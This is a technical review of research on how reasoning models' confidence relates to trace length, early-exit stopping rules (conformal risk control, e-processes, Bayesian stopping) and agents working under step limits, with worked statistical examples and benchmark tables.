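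When a language model attempts the same question several times, its wrong answers are often longer than its right ones, as they are across different questions. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, had a small DeepSeek model attempt each of 500 mathematics problems 16 times. In random pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same problem, the right one was shorter 71.5% of the time on competition problems and 63.6% of the time on school problems. These averages come from only 31 competition problems and 96 school problems, because the model did not complete both a right and a wrong answer to the others.

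To control for difficulty, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, grouped 10,000 mathematics questions by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings. They found that length still helped to predict correctness within each group. Questions with the same rating may differ in difficulty for a particular model, so this is a weaker control than repeated attempts at one question.

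### Extra words and different plans

Long attempts might be less accurate because extra reasoning introduces mistakes, or because models write more when an attempt is already going badly. Wang and Reid (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* They sampled many attempts at each question from 25 models, then paired shorter and longer attempts that another model judged to follow the same plan. The longer attempt in each pair had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one.

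Length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 in Qwen3-4B without this matching, but the difference in accuracy between longer and shorter traces almost disappeared with it. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace was only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500. In five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, it was 1.9 points more accurate. Where longer traces did better, their extra text more often contained checks of the answer, whereas restating or elaborating made no difference.

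So extra words do little harm by themselves, and a model has no reason to lower its confidence just because it wrote a long answer. But the matching leaves out pairs in which the two attempts used different plans, and length may be most informative in those cases. A trace that is long because the model tried three methods and abandoned two is better evidence that the model struggled than one that explains a single method at length.

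### Partly solvable questions

Length can matter more on some questions than on others. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models answer mathematics questions repeatedly. They sorted the questions by how often the model solved them, and compared the length of each trace with the average length of correct answers to the same question.

Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on questions that a model solved more than 75% of the time, and stayed low on questions it solved at most 25% of the time. Length mattered mainly for questions between these two groups, where accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of right answers and was lower for shorter and longer ones. On these questions, an unusually short trace is also a reason for doubt, which an accumulator with a fixed bound would not predict.

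The method may exaggerate this peak. He and colleagues measured how far each answer's length was from the average length of the right answers, in units of the spread of those lengths. If a question has only a few right answers, none of them can be many units from that average, but wrong answers can. Accuracy would then appear to fall at both extremes even if length were unrelated to correctness. This problem is smaller for easy questions, which have many right answers, so it could also contribute to the difference between the groups.

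### Token confidence and length

A model's token probabilities might give information about an attempt that the attempt's length does not. Mallappa tested this on the same mathematics problems using DeepConf, an existing method that calculates a score from these probabilities instead of asking the model to state its confidence. At each token, DeepConf measures how strongly the model favours its top candidates for the next token. It averages these values over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the attempt's score.

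To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of trace length among attempts at the same problem, and kept only the part of the score that the line did not explain.

| Ranking of attempts at the same problem | AUROC, competition problems | AUROC, school problems |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest to longest | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest average token confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
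| The same score with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The last row is no better than chance. Most of the connection between length and this score comes from taking a minimum. A longer trace has more opportunities for a low average, just as the coldest day of a decade is usually colder than the coldest day of a single year, even if the climate hasn't changed. Token confidence drifts slowly, so averages over 2,048 tokens drift too. If it varied independently from one token to the next, averaging would smooth out most of the variation.

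Mallappa confirmed this within individual traces. On competition problems, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When the same values were shuffled, it fell by only 0.15.

Token confidence fluctuated more rapidly in wrong traces. After controlling for length, a score based on these fluctuations still separated right from wrong traces slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets. Adding the score to length did not improve the ranking. The audit covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, so token confidence may add more in larger models or on harder problems.

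Counts of hedging words have the same weakness. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that the number of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after adjustment for length. Devic and colleagues interpret a similar correlation in almost the opposite way. They suggest that length is informative because long traces contain more of these words, which tend to occur where the model could easily have continued in another direction. We can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right.

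### Confidence during right and wrong traces

In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) studied how confidence changes within a reasoning trace. They repeatedly prompted models for a trial answer as the models reasoned, and measured confidence by the average probability of that answer's tokens. In their examples from Qwen3-4B on AIME problems, confidence rose quickly and stayed high in traces that led to right answers, often long before the model stopped, but fluctuated in traces that led to wrong ones. Traces with right answers averaged 12,000 tokens, and those with wrong answers averaged more than 25,000.

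Some of that difference in length must come from comparing different problems, because harder problems produce both longer traces and more errors. The 32,000-token limit may also have cut off some traces before the model reached an answer, in which case the limit determined their length.

Confidence eventually rose in wrong traces too, so it distinguished right traces from wrong ones better at early steps than at late ones. A model's final confidence alone would not show the earlier instability. There may also be a selection effect, since many of the right traces have ended by the later steps, and those still running are probably from harder problems.

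In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from token confidence alone, without the question or the text of the trace. Predictions were generally better when they were based on 64-token stretches closer to the end of the trace.

The two findings don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of confidence. Hosseini and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured an answer it had to give at once, while Liu and colleagues measured how predictable its ordinary reasoning text was at each point. Neither group asked models to state their confidence along the way.

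### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be too confident on hard questions, and less overconfident or even underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. If language models share it, their confidence will fall too little on hard questions and will probably often be too high after long reasoning traces.

Michael and colleagues describe a dispute over its cause. Some psychologists point to motives, such as wanting to believe in one's own ability. Others regard it as partly a statistical artefact, because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and follows changes in difficulty imperfectly. Suppose that average confidence $p$ moves only a fraction $k$ as far as the true chance of success $q$, and that the two agree at some level $m$:

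$$p = m + k(q-m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p-q = (1-k)(m-q).$$

When $k$ is less than 1, confidence is too high on questions harder than $m$ and too low on easier ones. This pattern doesn't require any special bias towards hard questions.

The way researchers identify hard questions can also create the effect. If they call a question hard because most participants got it wrong, they will include some moderately difficult questions on which participants were unlucky. The bad luck didn't lower participants' confidence, so they will look overconfident.

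Michael and colleagues avoided this second problem with a test called LifeEval. A model guesses when a person of a given age and sex will die, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability, so luck doesn't affect which questions count as hard.

| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
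| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between these two extremes, stated confidence rose by about 0.56 points for every point of actual probability. On a straight line through them, the two are equal at about 66%. So the models show the effect, and the stated 34% is inaccurate for a user even if the effect is regression to the mean.

The effect was much weaker in reasoning models. For every ten-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence grew by an average of 1.7 points in the five reasoning models and 7.3 points in the other six. But LifeEval makes difficulty unusually obvious, because each question includes the allowed error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest tasks, although their difficulty ratings otherwise had little relation to their own success rates.

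### Do models discount enough for long thinking?

If a model's confidence already took full account of trace length, length would add no information once the stated confidence was known:

$$P(c=1 \mid p, L) = P(c=1 \mid p),$$

where $L$ is the length of the trace. Devic and colleagues found otherwise in OpenThinker2-32B. Among answers with the same stated confidence, length still helped to predict which were right. They also combined confidence and length, after putting both on a common scale, and gave them equal weight. This combination discriminated best in 110 of 120 tests, which covered four models, ten datasets and three confidence prompts.

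The flat ECE that Zeng and colleagues report doesn't rule out this shortfall. Suppose answers with 90% confidence are right 80% of the time after short traces and 75% after long ones, while answers with 60% confidence are right 60% and 55% of the time. If 90% of the short-trace answers and half of the long-trace answers have the higher confidence, the ECE is nine points for short traces and ten for long ones, even though answers at each confidence level are five points less likely to be right after a long trace.

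Models may also lower their confidence after naturally long traces because of the doubts and failed attempts they contain, rather than their length. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that altered the expressions in models' reasoning, which changed its length. The change in length had almost no effect on confidence in most models, and the direction of the effect varied. Ignoring length would be sensible when the extra length is only padding, but it would miss any information that length adds to the content.

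The evidence thus favours a larger discount, at least for the models that Devic and colleagues tested, all of which derive from Qwen2.5. An evaluator could add one by including length in Platt scaling:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \alpha\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta - \gamma\log L .$$

A positive $\gamma$ lowers confidence after long traces, and a $\gamma$ of zero gives length no effect. The value would have to be set using answers to similar questions. In the eight models Althoubi tested, the AUROC of length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on other question sets than on MATH-500. In most of them, it fell more than the AUROC of any other signal tested.

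### Training that rewards short or long traces

Developers can change what a long trace means by rewarding or penalizing length during training. He et al. tested two simple rewards that each gave one point for a right answer. One then subtracted the trace's length as a share of the maximum, and the other added it.

When rewarded for short traces, Qwen3-4B at first wrote less without losing accuracy. Later in training, its average trace length rose again, mainly because wrong answers became longer. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete solutions. Rewarding long traces produced longer reasoning, but the later increases came with more repetition.

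They did not measure how these changes affected length as a predictor of correctness. Longer wrong answers could make length a better predictor, but a long trace would then be a sign that the reasoning had broken down, even on a question that was not especially hard. Repetition would probably make length a worse predictor, since it can lengthen both right and wrong answers.

Training can affect the length of answers even when length is not an explicit target. A common method called GRPO divides each answer's reward signal by the number of tokens in the answer. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is 0.001 per token if the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 per token if it has 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

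Devic and colleagues tested whether this quirk explains why long traces are less accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO and with a variant that doesn't divide by length. Averaged over ten datasets, the AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with the variant, so the quirk was not the main cause. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and 0.569 with the variant. Because training made length slightly more informative and stated confidence less so, a correction fitted to the original model would give both the wrong weight afterwards.

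## Can confidence be trusted when reasoning is stopped early?

A reasoning model often reaches its final answer well before it stops thinking, so stopping it early can save many tokens. But a rule that stops the model once its confidence is high will also stop it when its confidence is high only by chance. This can make confidence less reliable at an early stopping point than elsewhere in the same reasoning trace.

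In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) give an example with Qwen3-32B. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model must say how old the second person will be in ten years. At set points, the software pauses the model's reasoning, adds the marker that ends thinking and the words "Final answer:", and lets the model write a short answer. The software then either returns that answer or discards it and lets the model continue reasoning from the same point.

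| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109, and 99 is the person's age now. The model stopped by itself after 1,060 tokens, and the second half of its reasoning didn't change its answer. But a rule that exits when two successive answers agree would have returned 99 after 128 tokens. A rule that needs three matching answers would have exited at 1,024 tokens, saving only 36.

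### Signals for an early exit

DEER, a method from 2025, interrupts the model where its reasoning changes direction and has it give a provisional answer. It stops the reasoning if the average probability of the answer's tokens is above a threshold. Certaindex instead uses agreement between successive answers. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Certaindex that asks for an answer at regular intervals and stops the reasoning after eight matching answers in a row.

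Other methods use a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from a model's hidden states. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and had another model grade the intermediate answer in each part. They then trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state at the end of each part, whether that part's answer was correct. For one model, the probe was right 79% of the time at the end of a part, and only 14 percentage points less often when a tenth of the part had been written.

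*LYNX*, by Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), applies a similar probe during generation, whenever the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To get training examples, the researchers forced the model to answer at each of these words and checked each answer.

Some probes predict whether the model has reached its final answer, rather than whether that answer is correct. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, point out that a model may never solve some questions, so a rule that stops reasoning only when the answer is right could use the whole budget. One of their probes therefore predicts whether the current answer matches the one the model would give with its full budget. The probe by Nagle and colleagues predicts whether the model's final answer has already appeared in the trace.

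Dong and colleagues trained a classifier on the provisional answers and their probabilities to predict whether stopping is safe. They count stopping as safe if the current answer is right, or if the model would get the question wrong anyway. On a question the model can't solve, a perfect classifier would therefore give a wrong answer a score of 100%. A high score from such a method is a good reason to stop, but it can't serve as confidence in the answer.

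### Accuracy and tokens saved

Akgül and colleagues compared LYNX with DEER on the mathematics problems in MATH-500. LYNX has a setting from 70% to 97%, and higher settings make it stop the model's reasoning later.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: accuracy | Tokens saved | QwQ-32B: accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 68.0% | 0% | 91.0% | 0% |
| DEER | 66.8% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 22.1% |
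| LYNX at 95% | 76.2% | 35.5% | 90.8% | 22.4% |
| LYNX at 70% | 60.2% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 50.1% |

At the 95% setting, the small model's accuracy rose by 8 percentage points. The abstract reports 12 points, but 12% is the relative increase. Some of the improvement may come from stopping traces that would otherwise have looped until they ran out of tokens. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, QwQ-32B lost accuracy at every setting, though that test has only 30 problems.

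These were early results. Nagle and colleagues' method shortened reasoning by 14% to 55% on average, depending on the question set. Its trade-off between accuracy and length was among the best available in 14 of 16 model-test combinations. Certaindex saved many tokens in the same comparison but lost a lot of accuracy.

Dong and colleagues compared early exits with a simpler fixed budget, which cuts every trace off after the same number of tokens. For each method, they allowed at most 5% of all questions to go from right with full reasoning to wrong when stopped early. Under that limit, rules based on a single signal, such as answer probability or agreement, saved fewer tokens than the fixed budget in 13 of 15 combinations of model and test. If a signal is sometimes high for a wrong answer, it can meet the limit only with a very high threshold, and then the model stops early on few questions.

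The trained classifier, which combines several signals, did better, saving 22.7% of tokens on average compared with 20.5% for the fixed budget. It saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed budget for the Qwen3 models on mathematics, but on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the fixed budget saved 4 to 14 points more.

These savings apply if the software can resume a paused trace without reprocessing it. On mathematics with the Qwen3 models, the classifier's advantage disappeared once each token sent back to the model counted as 3% to 8% of a newly generated one.

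### Calibration of the probes

The probes trained by Zhang and colleagues were well calibrated on questions like those in their training data. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly 0.10 or less, with a maximum of 0.14. Using a probe to decide when to stop reasoning saved up to 24% of tokens without reducing accuracy.

Calibration was much worse on kinds of questions the probe had not been trained on. For one Llama model, a probe trained on AIME problems had an ECE of 0.10 on AIME, while probes trained on easier mathematics had an ECE of 0.25 or 0.28 and one trained on logic puzzles had 0.31. The logic probe still separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the AIME probe did, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.80. But it gave the answers the wrong probabilities, so a threshold of 0.9 would have corresponded to a different accuracy on each test.

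Wu and colleagues found that their correctness probe was overconfident, and they attribute this to test questions the model couldn't solve. The probe that predicted agreement with the full-budget answer was better calibrated. Their method saved up to 60% of thinking tokens on questions similar to the training data, and up to 20% on other tests.

Zhang and colleagues calculated ECE over all the intermediate answers in their test data. An early-exit rule returns only answers whose readings passed the threshold, and these can be far less well calibrated than the full set.

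### Selection by noisy readings

Suppose the software could calculate the exact probability that a provisional answer is right, given everything it has observed so far. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the answer at check $t$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_t$ be this exact probability. If the decision to stop at check $\tau$ depends only on what the software has observed by then, stopping adds no information, so

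$$P(c_\tau = 1 \mid \text{everything observed up to } \tau) = p_\tau .$$

When the software stops the reasoning at an exact probability of 85%, the answer is therefore right 85% of the time, whether the software checked the probability once or a hundred times. For the same reason, the odds in the coin example did not depend on why the person stopped flipping.

A noisy reading doesn't have this property. Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is 70% throughout the trace. Each reading is 70% plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the rule exits at the first reading of 85% or more. A single reading is that high 6.7% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten readings is that high is

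$$1-(1-0.067)^{10} \approx 0.50 .$$

For about half of such questions, reasoning stops within ten checks with a confidence reading of at least 85%, but only 70% of those answers are right. The table shows the results for higher thresholds.

| Exit threshold | Questions that exit within ten checks | Mean reading at exit | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 50% | 89% | 70% |
| 91% | 16% | 95% | 70% |
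| 95% | 6% | 98% | 70% |

Raising the confidence threshold for stopping reduces the number of early exits, but the readings that still pass it are even more overconfident. Checking more often causes more mistaken exits. With the threshold at 85%, the model would stop on 7% of questions after a single check and on 87% within thirty checks.

A signal can have this problem even if it is perfectly calibrated at each check. Suppose half of all provisional answers are right, and they don't change during the trace. Every reading is either 90% or 10%. Right answers get 90% nine times out of ten, and wrong answers one time in ten. At any single check, 90% of the answers with a reading of 90% are right, and ECE is zero.

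If the software checks an answer up to ten times and stops at the first reading of 90%, it stops on almost all the right answers. It also stops on 65% of the wrong ones, because each has ten chances to get a high reading by luck. Only 61% of the answers it stops on are right, so the signal is overconfident by 29 points. This happens because each reading doesn't include the evidence from earlier ones. If an answer gets three readings of 10% and then one of 90%, the probability that it is right, given all four readings, is about 1%.

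Averaging several readings helps if their errors are independent. In the example with a true chance of 70%, the average of ten readings has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so it would almost never reach 85%. Wu and colleagues average their probe's output over ten steps. But successive readings of a real trace are not independent, and averaging can't remove an error that persists across them.

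### Conformal risk control

Another remedy is to choose the threshold by counting mistakes at the exits themselves. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, do this with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses questions with known answers to limit how often a rule goes wrong. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the model on validation questions, recording its provisional answer and the signal at every check.
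2. For each possible threshold, find where each question would have exited, and count the questions that would have exited early with a wrong answer.
3. Divide by the number of validation questions, and add a margin because a small sample may look better than it should.
4. Among the thresholds whose adjusted error rate is acceptable, choose the one that wastes the least reasoning.

The count includes answers that stopped early because the signal crossed the threshold by chance, so the signal doesn't have to be calibrated. Without the margin in step 3, thresholds chosen on 50 AIME problems often led to more errors on new problems than the user had allowed. With the margin, the error rate stayed below the user's limit.

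However, the limit applies to early exits with wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those that never exit early. In the noisy example, a threshold of 91% would meet a 5% limit, ignoring the margin for a small sample. About 16% of questions would exit early with readings above 91%, but only 70% of those answers would be right. Wrong early exits would account for just under 5% of all questions.

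Dong and colleagues use a related method, which shows how much data such a promise needs. Suppose a rule loses $k$ of $n$ calibration questions. They accept it only if so few losses would be unlikely for a rule that really loses a share $\alpha$ of questions:

$$P\bigl(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le k\bigr)\le\delta .$$

With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, a rule that loses none of 50 questions still fails, because a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would have no losses 7.7% of the time, which is more than $\delta$ allows. The operator needs at least 59 questions without a loss.

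Low risk doesn't mean high accuracy, because stopping early can't lose a question that the model would get wrong anyway. On MMLU-Pro, the classifier used with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model met the 5% risk limit even though 41% of the model's answers were wrong, compared with 40% with full reasoning.

Both methods assume that later questions resemble the calibration questions. When Dong and colleagues applied rules calibrated on one test to another, the rules exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new test fixed this. In a smaller experiment with mathematics and science questions, Wang and colleagues' limits held after such a change. A larger safety margin can compensate for some change in the questions, but neither method guarantees that it will.

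The Conformal Thinking method also has a lower threshold for abandoning a question. This threshold rises as the trace gets longer, and the software stops the reasoning if the signal falls below it. The model couldn't solve most of the questions stopped this way. An answer returned at that point deserves low confidence, even if it took as many tokens as an answer that passed the upper threshold.

### The guarantee in LYNX

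LYNX sets its threshold with an older conformal method. Akgül and colleagues take the calibration examples in which the model would have answered correctly if stopped at a word such as "wait", and record the probe's score $p$ for each. For a chosen level $1-\delta$, they find the number $q$ such that $1-p\le q$ in a share $1-\delta$ of these examples. The model then stops reasoning and answers whenever $1-p\le q$. They conclude that at least a share $1-\delta$ of these early answers will be correct.

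The calculation leaves out the examples with wrong answers, so that conclusion doesn't follow. It ensures only that about $1-\delta$ of the right answers qualify for an exit. Suppose there are 100 right and 100 wrong answers. At a 90% setting, about 90 of the right answers would qualify. If 60 of the wrong ones also scored high enough to qualify, only about 60% of the qualifying answers would be right.

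The formula would also make exits easier at higher settings, which conflicts with the paper's finding that LYNX saved fewer tokens at those settings. A worked example in the paper suggests a different rule, under which the model exits only when calibration rules out continuing. If this rule let through at most 5% of wrong answers at each check, and the checks were independent, a trace with a wrong answer at twenty checks could still have a 64% chance of exiting at one of them. Under either rule, a setting of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of the answers returned early are right.

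### E-processes

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, avoid the need for validation questions. Their method, published in October 2026, works like a gambler who bets that the signal is rising. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after $t$ parts of the trace has

$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_i\phi_i).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the amount by which the signal exceeds its slow moving average, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of the money that the gambler bets, which can be at most half and must be chosen before seeing $\phi_i$. If the signal is 0.4 above its average and the gambler bets half, the money grows by 20%. The software exits when the total reaches $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the target is 10 units, and reaching it takes 13 such wins in a row.

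If the signal has no upward trend, the expected value of $\phi_i$ is never positive, so the bets make no money on average and the gambler's expected total stays at or below 1. A gambler who reaches 10 units with probability $q$ and then stops has an expected total of at least $10q$, so $q$ can be at most 10%. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds over the whole trace, however often the software checks.

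The 10% limit applies to false alarms about the signal, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't limit the probability that an early answer is wrong. Their main signal is how many times in a row the model has given the same answer. If a persistent error makes the model settle on a wrong answer, this signal still rises, so the exit doesn't count as a false alarm. The inequality also holds only if the signal has no upward trend relative to its average, and a moving average that lags behind the signal can break this condition.

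The method with this signal averaged 56.7% accuracy across twelve combinations of model and test while using at most half of the tokens, compared with 54.5% for the best version of Conformal Thinking. When both methods could also give up on questions, they averaged 57.4% and 44.1%, respectively. Full reasoning averaged 72.6%.

The method performed worse with signals based on the model's confidence, because these often rise early and then stay level. The method responds to changes in the signal, so a steady 99% may not trigger an exit, while a rise from 20% to 50% can. An exit therefore gives little indication of what confidence the model should state.

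### Bayesian stopping over repeated samples

Software can also save tokens by limiting how many attempts a model makes at a question. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (February 2026), Huang, Ma and Zhou keep sampling until one answer is probably the model's most frequent. Their method starts with information about how the model's answers are usually distributed and updates the probabilities after each attempt.

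With only two possible answers, this is Wald's test again. If the model gives its more frequent answer with probability $p_1$, the software stops when the leading answer is ahead by

$$\left\lceil\frac{\log\bigl((1-\delta)/\delta\bigr)}{\log\bigl(p_1/(1-p_1)\bigr)}\right\rceil$$

attempts, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a target of 95%, the lead must be eight if $p_1$ is 60% and three if it is 80%. With more than two answers, the software has to consider every way in which the answers seen so far could match the expected frequencies. Huang and colleagues show that it can save most of this work, with almost no loss, by counting only the two leading answers separately and grouping the rest.

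They tested the rule on simulated answers, where they knew the true distribution and the most frequent answer had a probability of 50%.

| Target | Exact probability: leader is the most frequent answer | Attempts | Rule without prior information: leader is the most frequent answer | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.1% | 4.0 | 50.4% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 96.2% | 12.1 | 99.5% | 24.6 |

The exact probability met its target at every level tested. It slightly exceeded the target because each new attempt changes the probability in a jump, which usually carries it past the threshold. The rule without prior information starts from the assumption that all splits between two answers are equally likely. After one attempt, it calculates a 75% chance that the answer seen is the more frequent one, so it stops immediately when the target is 70%, even though the true chance was 50%.

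Even the exact version does not guarantee that the answer is right. Huang and colleagues tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, using other questions to estimate the distribution of answers. With a target of 95%, the software stopped after one attempt by Qwen-2.5-72B. It returned the model's most frequent answer 95.3% of the time, but the answer was right only 86.3% of the time. Anyone who took the 95% as confidence in the answer would have been overconfident by about nine points, because the model's most frequent answer is sometimes wrong.

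### Average error rates and single answers

Even a guarantee about the rate of wrong answers would hold only on average across questions. Suppose a rule returns 1,000 early answers and 50 of them are wrong. If 900 answer easy questions and 9 of those are wrong, then 41 of the 100 answers to hard questions are wrong. The overall error rate is the guaranteed 5%, but an early answer to a hard question has only a 59% chance of being right.

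To give each early answer its own confidence, an evaluator needs a separate correction based on answers that exited early. The evaluator could group these answers by the reading at exit, the number of earlier checks and the exit threshold, then count how many in each group were right. In the noisy example, this would turn every reading above 85% into 70%. A correction fitted to readings from all points in the trace would not do this. In the example with readings of only 90% or 10%, it would leave 90% unchanged, although only 61% of the answers that exited were right.

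### Confidence after an unexpected cut

If a token limit stops a model's reasoning without warning, the model should state the probability that its current answer is right, not the probability that it would eventually have solved the problem. In the age problem, stopping after 256 tokens produces the answer 112. The model would have reached 109 with more time, but that is no reason to be confident in 112.

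Whether a model finished reasoning can help predict whether its answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a limit of 2,000 tokens. It finishes reasoning on 60 and gets 54 of them right. The limit cuts it off on the other 40, and it gets 16 of those right. If it states 70% confidence every time, it is calibrated over all 100 answers, but it is underconfident by 20 points when it finished and overconfident by 30 points when it was cut off.

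If an early-exit rule stopped the reasoning, the right correction to the stated confidence depends on why it stopped. Confidence in an answer that passed an upper threshold should be corrected for the possibility that the reading was high by chance, while confidence should be low if the software gave up on the question. The model may have no information about which threshold ended its reasoning, so the service that applies the rule would have to make the correction or tell the model which threshold it was.

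The evidence on whether a model's stated confidence is accurate after its reasoning is cut short is indirect. The early-exit rules described above use token probabilities, agreement or hidden states, so their results don't test stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues asked models to state their confidence at cuts along the reasoning trace, but they placed the cuts according to each trace's natural length, which a service can't know in advance.

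A more direct test would be to ask a model the same questions with and without a hidden token limit, using the same wording each time to ask for its confidence. Researchers could then compare how often answers given with 80% confidence were right when the reasoning was cut off and when it finished naturally. If the interrupted answers were right less often, the model would not be lowering its confidence enough to account for the missing reasoning.

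## How confident should an agent with a step limit be?

An agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and receives the result of each action before it takes the next. Developers usually set a step limit, because every step costs money and some agents would otherwise never stop. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing has failed, even if it needed only one more step. An agent's stated confidence should therefore depend on the limit from the start, even though the limit is no evidence of how hard the task is.

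Suppose an agent can solve 60% of its tasks, and each step finishes a solvable task with a probability of 5%. A solvable task is still unfinished after $N$ steps with probability $0.95^N$, so

$$P(\text{success within } N \text{ steps}) = 0.6\,(1-0.95^N).$$

The right opening confidence is 38% with a limit of 20 steps and 57% with a limit of 60. An agent that stated 48% in both cases would be calibrated only on average over the two limits.

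The right confidence then changes as the agent works. After $k$ steps without success, it is

$$P(\text{success} \mid k \text{ steps used}) = \frac{0.6\,(0.95^k-0.95^N)}{0.4+0.6\times 0.95^k}.$$

The denominator is the share of tasks still unfinished after $k$ steps, and the numerator is the share that the agent will finish between step $k$ and the limit. The table shows the result for a limit of 60 steps.

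| Steps used without success | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance of finishing a solvable task in time | Right confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 20 | 35% | 87% | 30% |
| 40 | 16% | 64% | 10% |
| 55 | 8% | 23% | 2% |

Confidence falls because slow progress suggests that the task is unsolvable, which is the second view's reason for discounting time, and because fewer steps remain. An agent starting a new task with a limit of 40 steps should be 52% confident, but an agent that has used 20 of its 60 steps should be only 30% confident, even though it also has 40 left.

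Real agents also get signs of progress, such as a software test that starts to pass, so their confidence on a particular task may rightly rise. But their average confidence over all tasks should stay the same. After 20 steps, the agent in the example has finished 38% of its tasks, and its confidence in each of the other 62% should have fallen to 30%. If finished tasks count as 100%, the average is still 57%.

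### Success under different limits

How much a larger limit helps depends on the agent. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents on computer tasks, doubling the limit from 20 to 40 steps raised Claude Opus 5's success rate by only 1.8 percentage points. Claude had reached the 20-step limit in 0.5% of rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached it in 89.2% of rounds, and its success rate rose from 3.0% to 13.0%. Claude's confidence should therefore hardly change between these limits, while Gemini's should roughly quadruple.

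How much extra steps help also depends on the kind of task. *SceneActBench* (2026) scores agents that work on 3D scenes. From 10 steps to 150, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the agent, and the agents' ranking changed. Scores on tasks involving cameras rose by an average of 51.3 points, but on tasks involving jointed objects the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.1.

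Reaching the limit doesn't prove that more steps would have helped. In *DetourBench* (2026), 95 of 99 failed runs reached the limit, which was one and a half times the length of the shortest solution, but the paper did not test other limits. In the model above, every failed run reaches the limit, but when the limit is 60 steps, 94% of the failures are on tasks the agent could never have solved.

*SceneActBench* calculated its scores for each limit afterwards from checkpoints, so the agents could not adapt to the limits. An agent that has been told its limit may work differently. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. This information did not help much without further training. With 36 steps, Qwen3.5-9B completed 37% of its tasks in time,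 and the 4B version completed 19%.

Lamb and colleagues then trained the models with rewards that depended on staying within the budget. The trained 9B models did more per step when the limit was lower, making about 1.9 calls to other software per step with a limit of 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a limit of 32. A model trained only to complete the tasks made about one call per step whatever the limit.

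A step limit can change an agent's chance of finishing at each step, but only if the agent is told about it. If knowing it had 20 steps led the agent in the example to work faster, raising that chance from 5% to 8%, its confidence at the start should be 49% instead of 38%.

An agent unprepared for a short limit may also fail to give any answer. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTurn*, studied agents that search for small details in images by zooming in repeatedly. When they cut the limit from 32 turns to 4, the accuracy of an existing agent, Mini-o3, fell from 48.0% to 26.5% on a hard set of images, because the agent often asked for another zoom when it should have answered.

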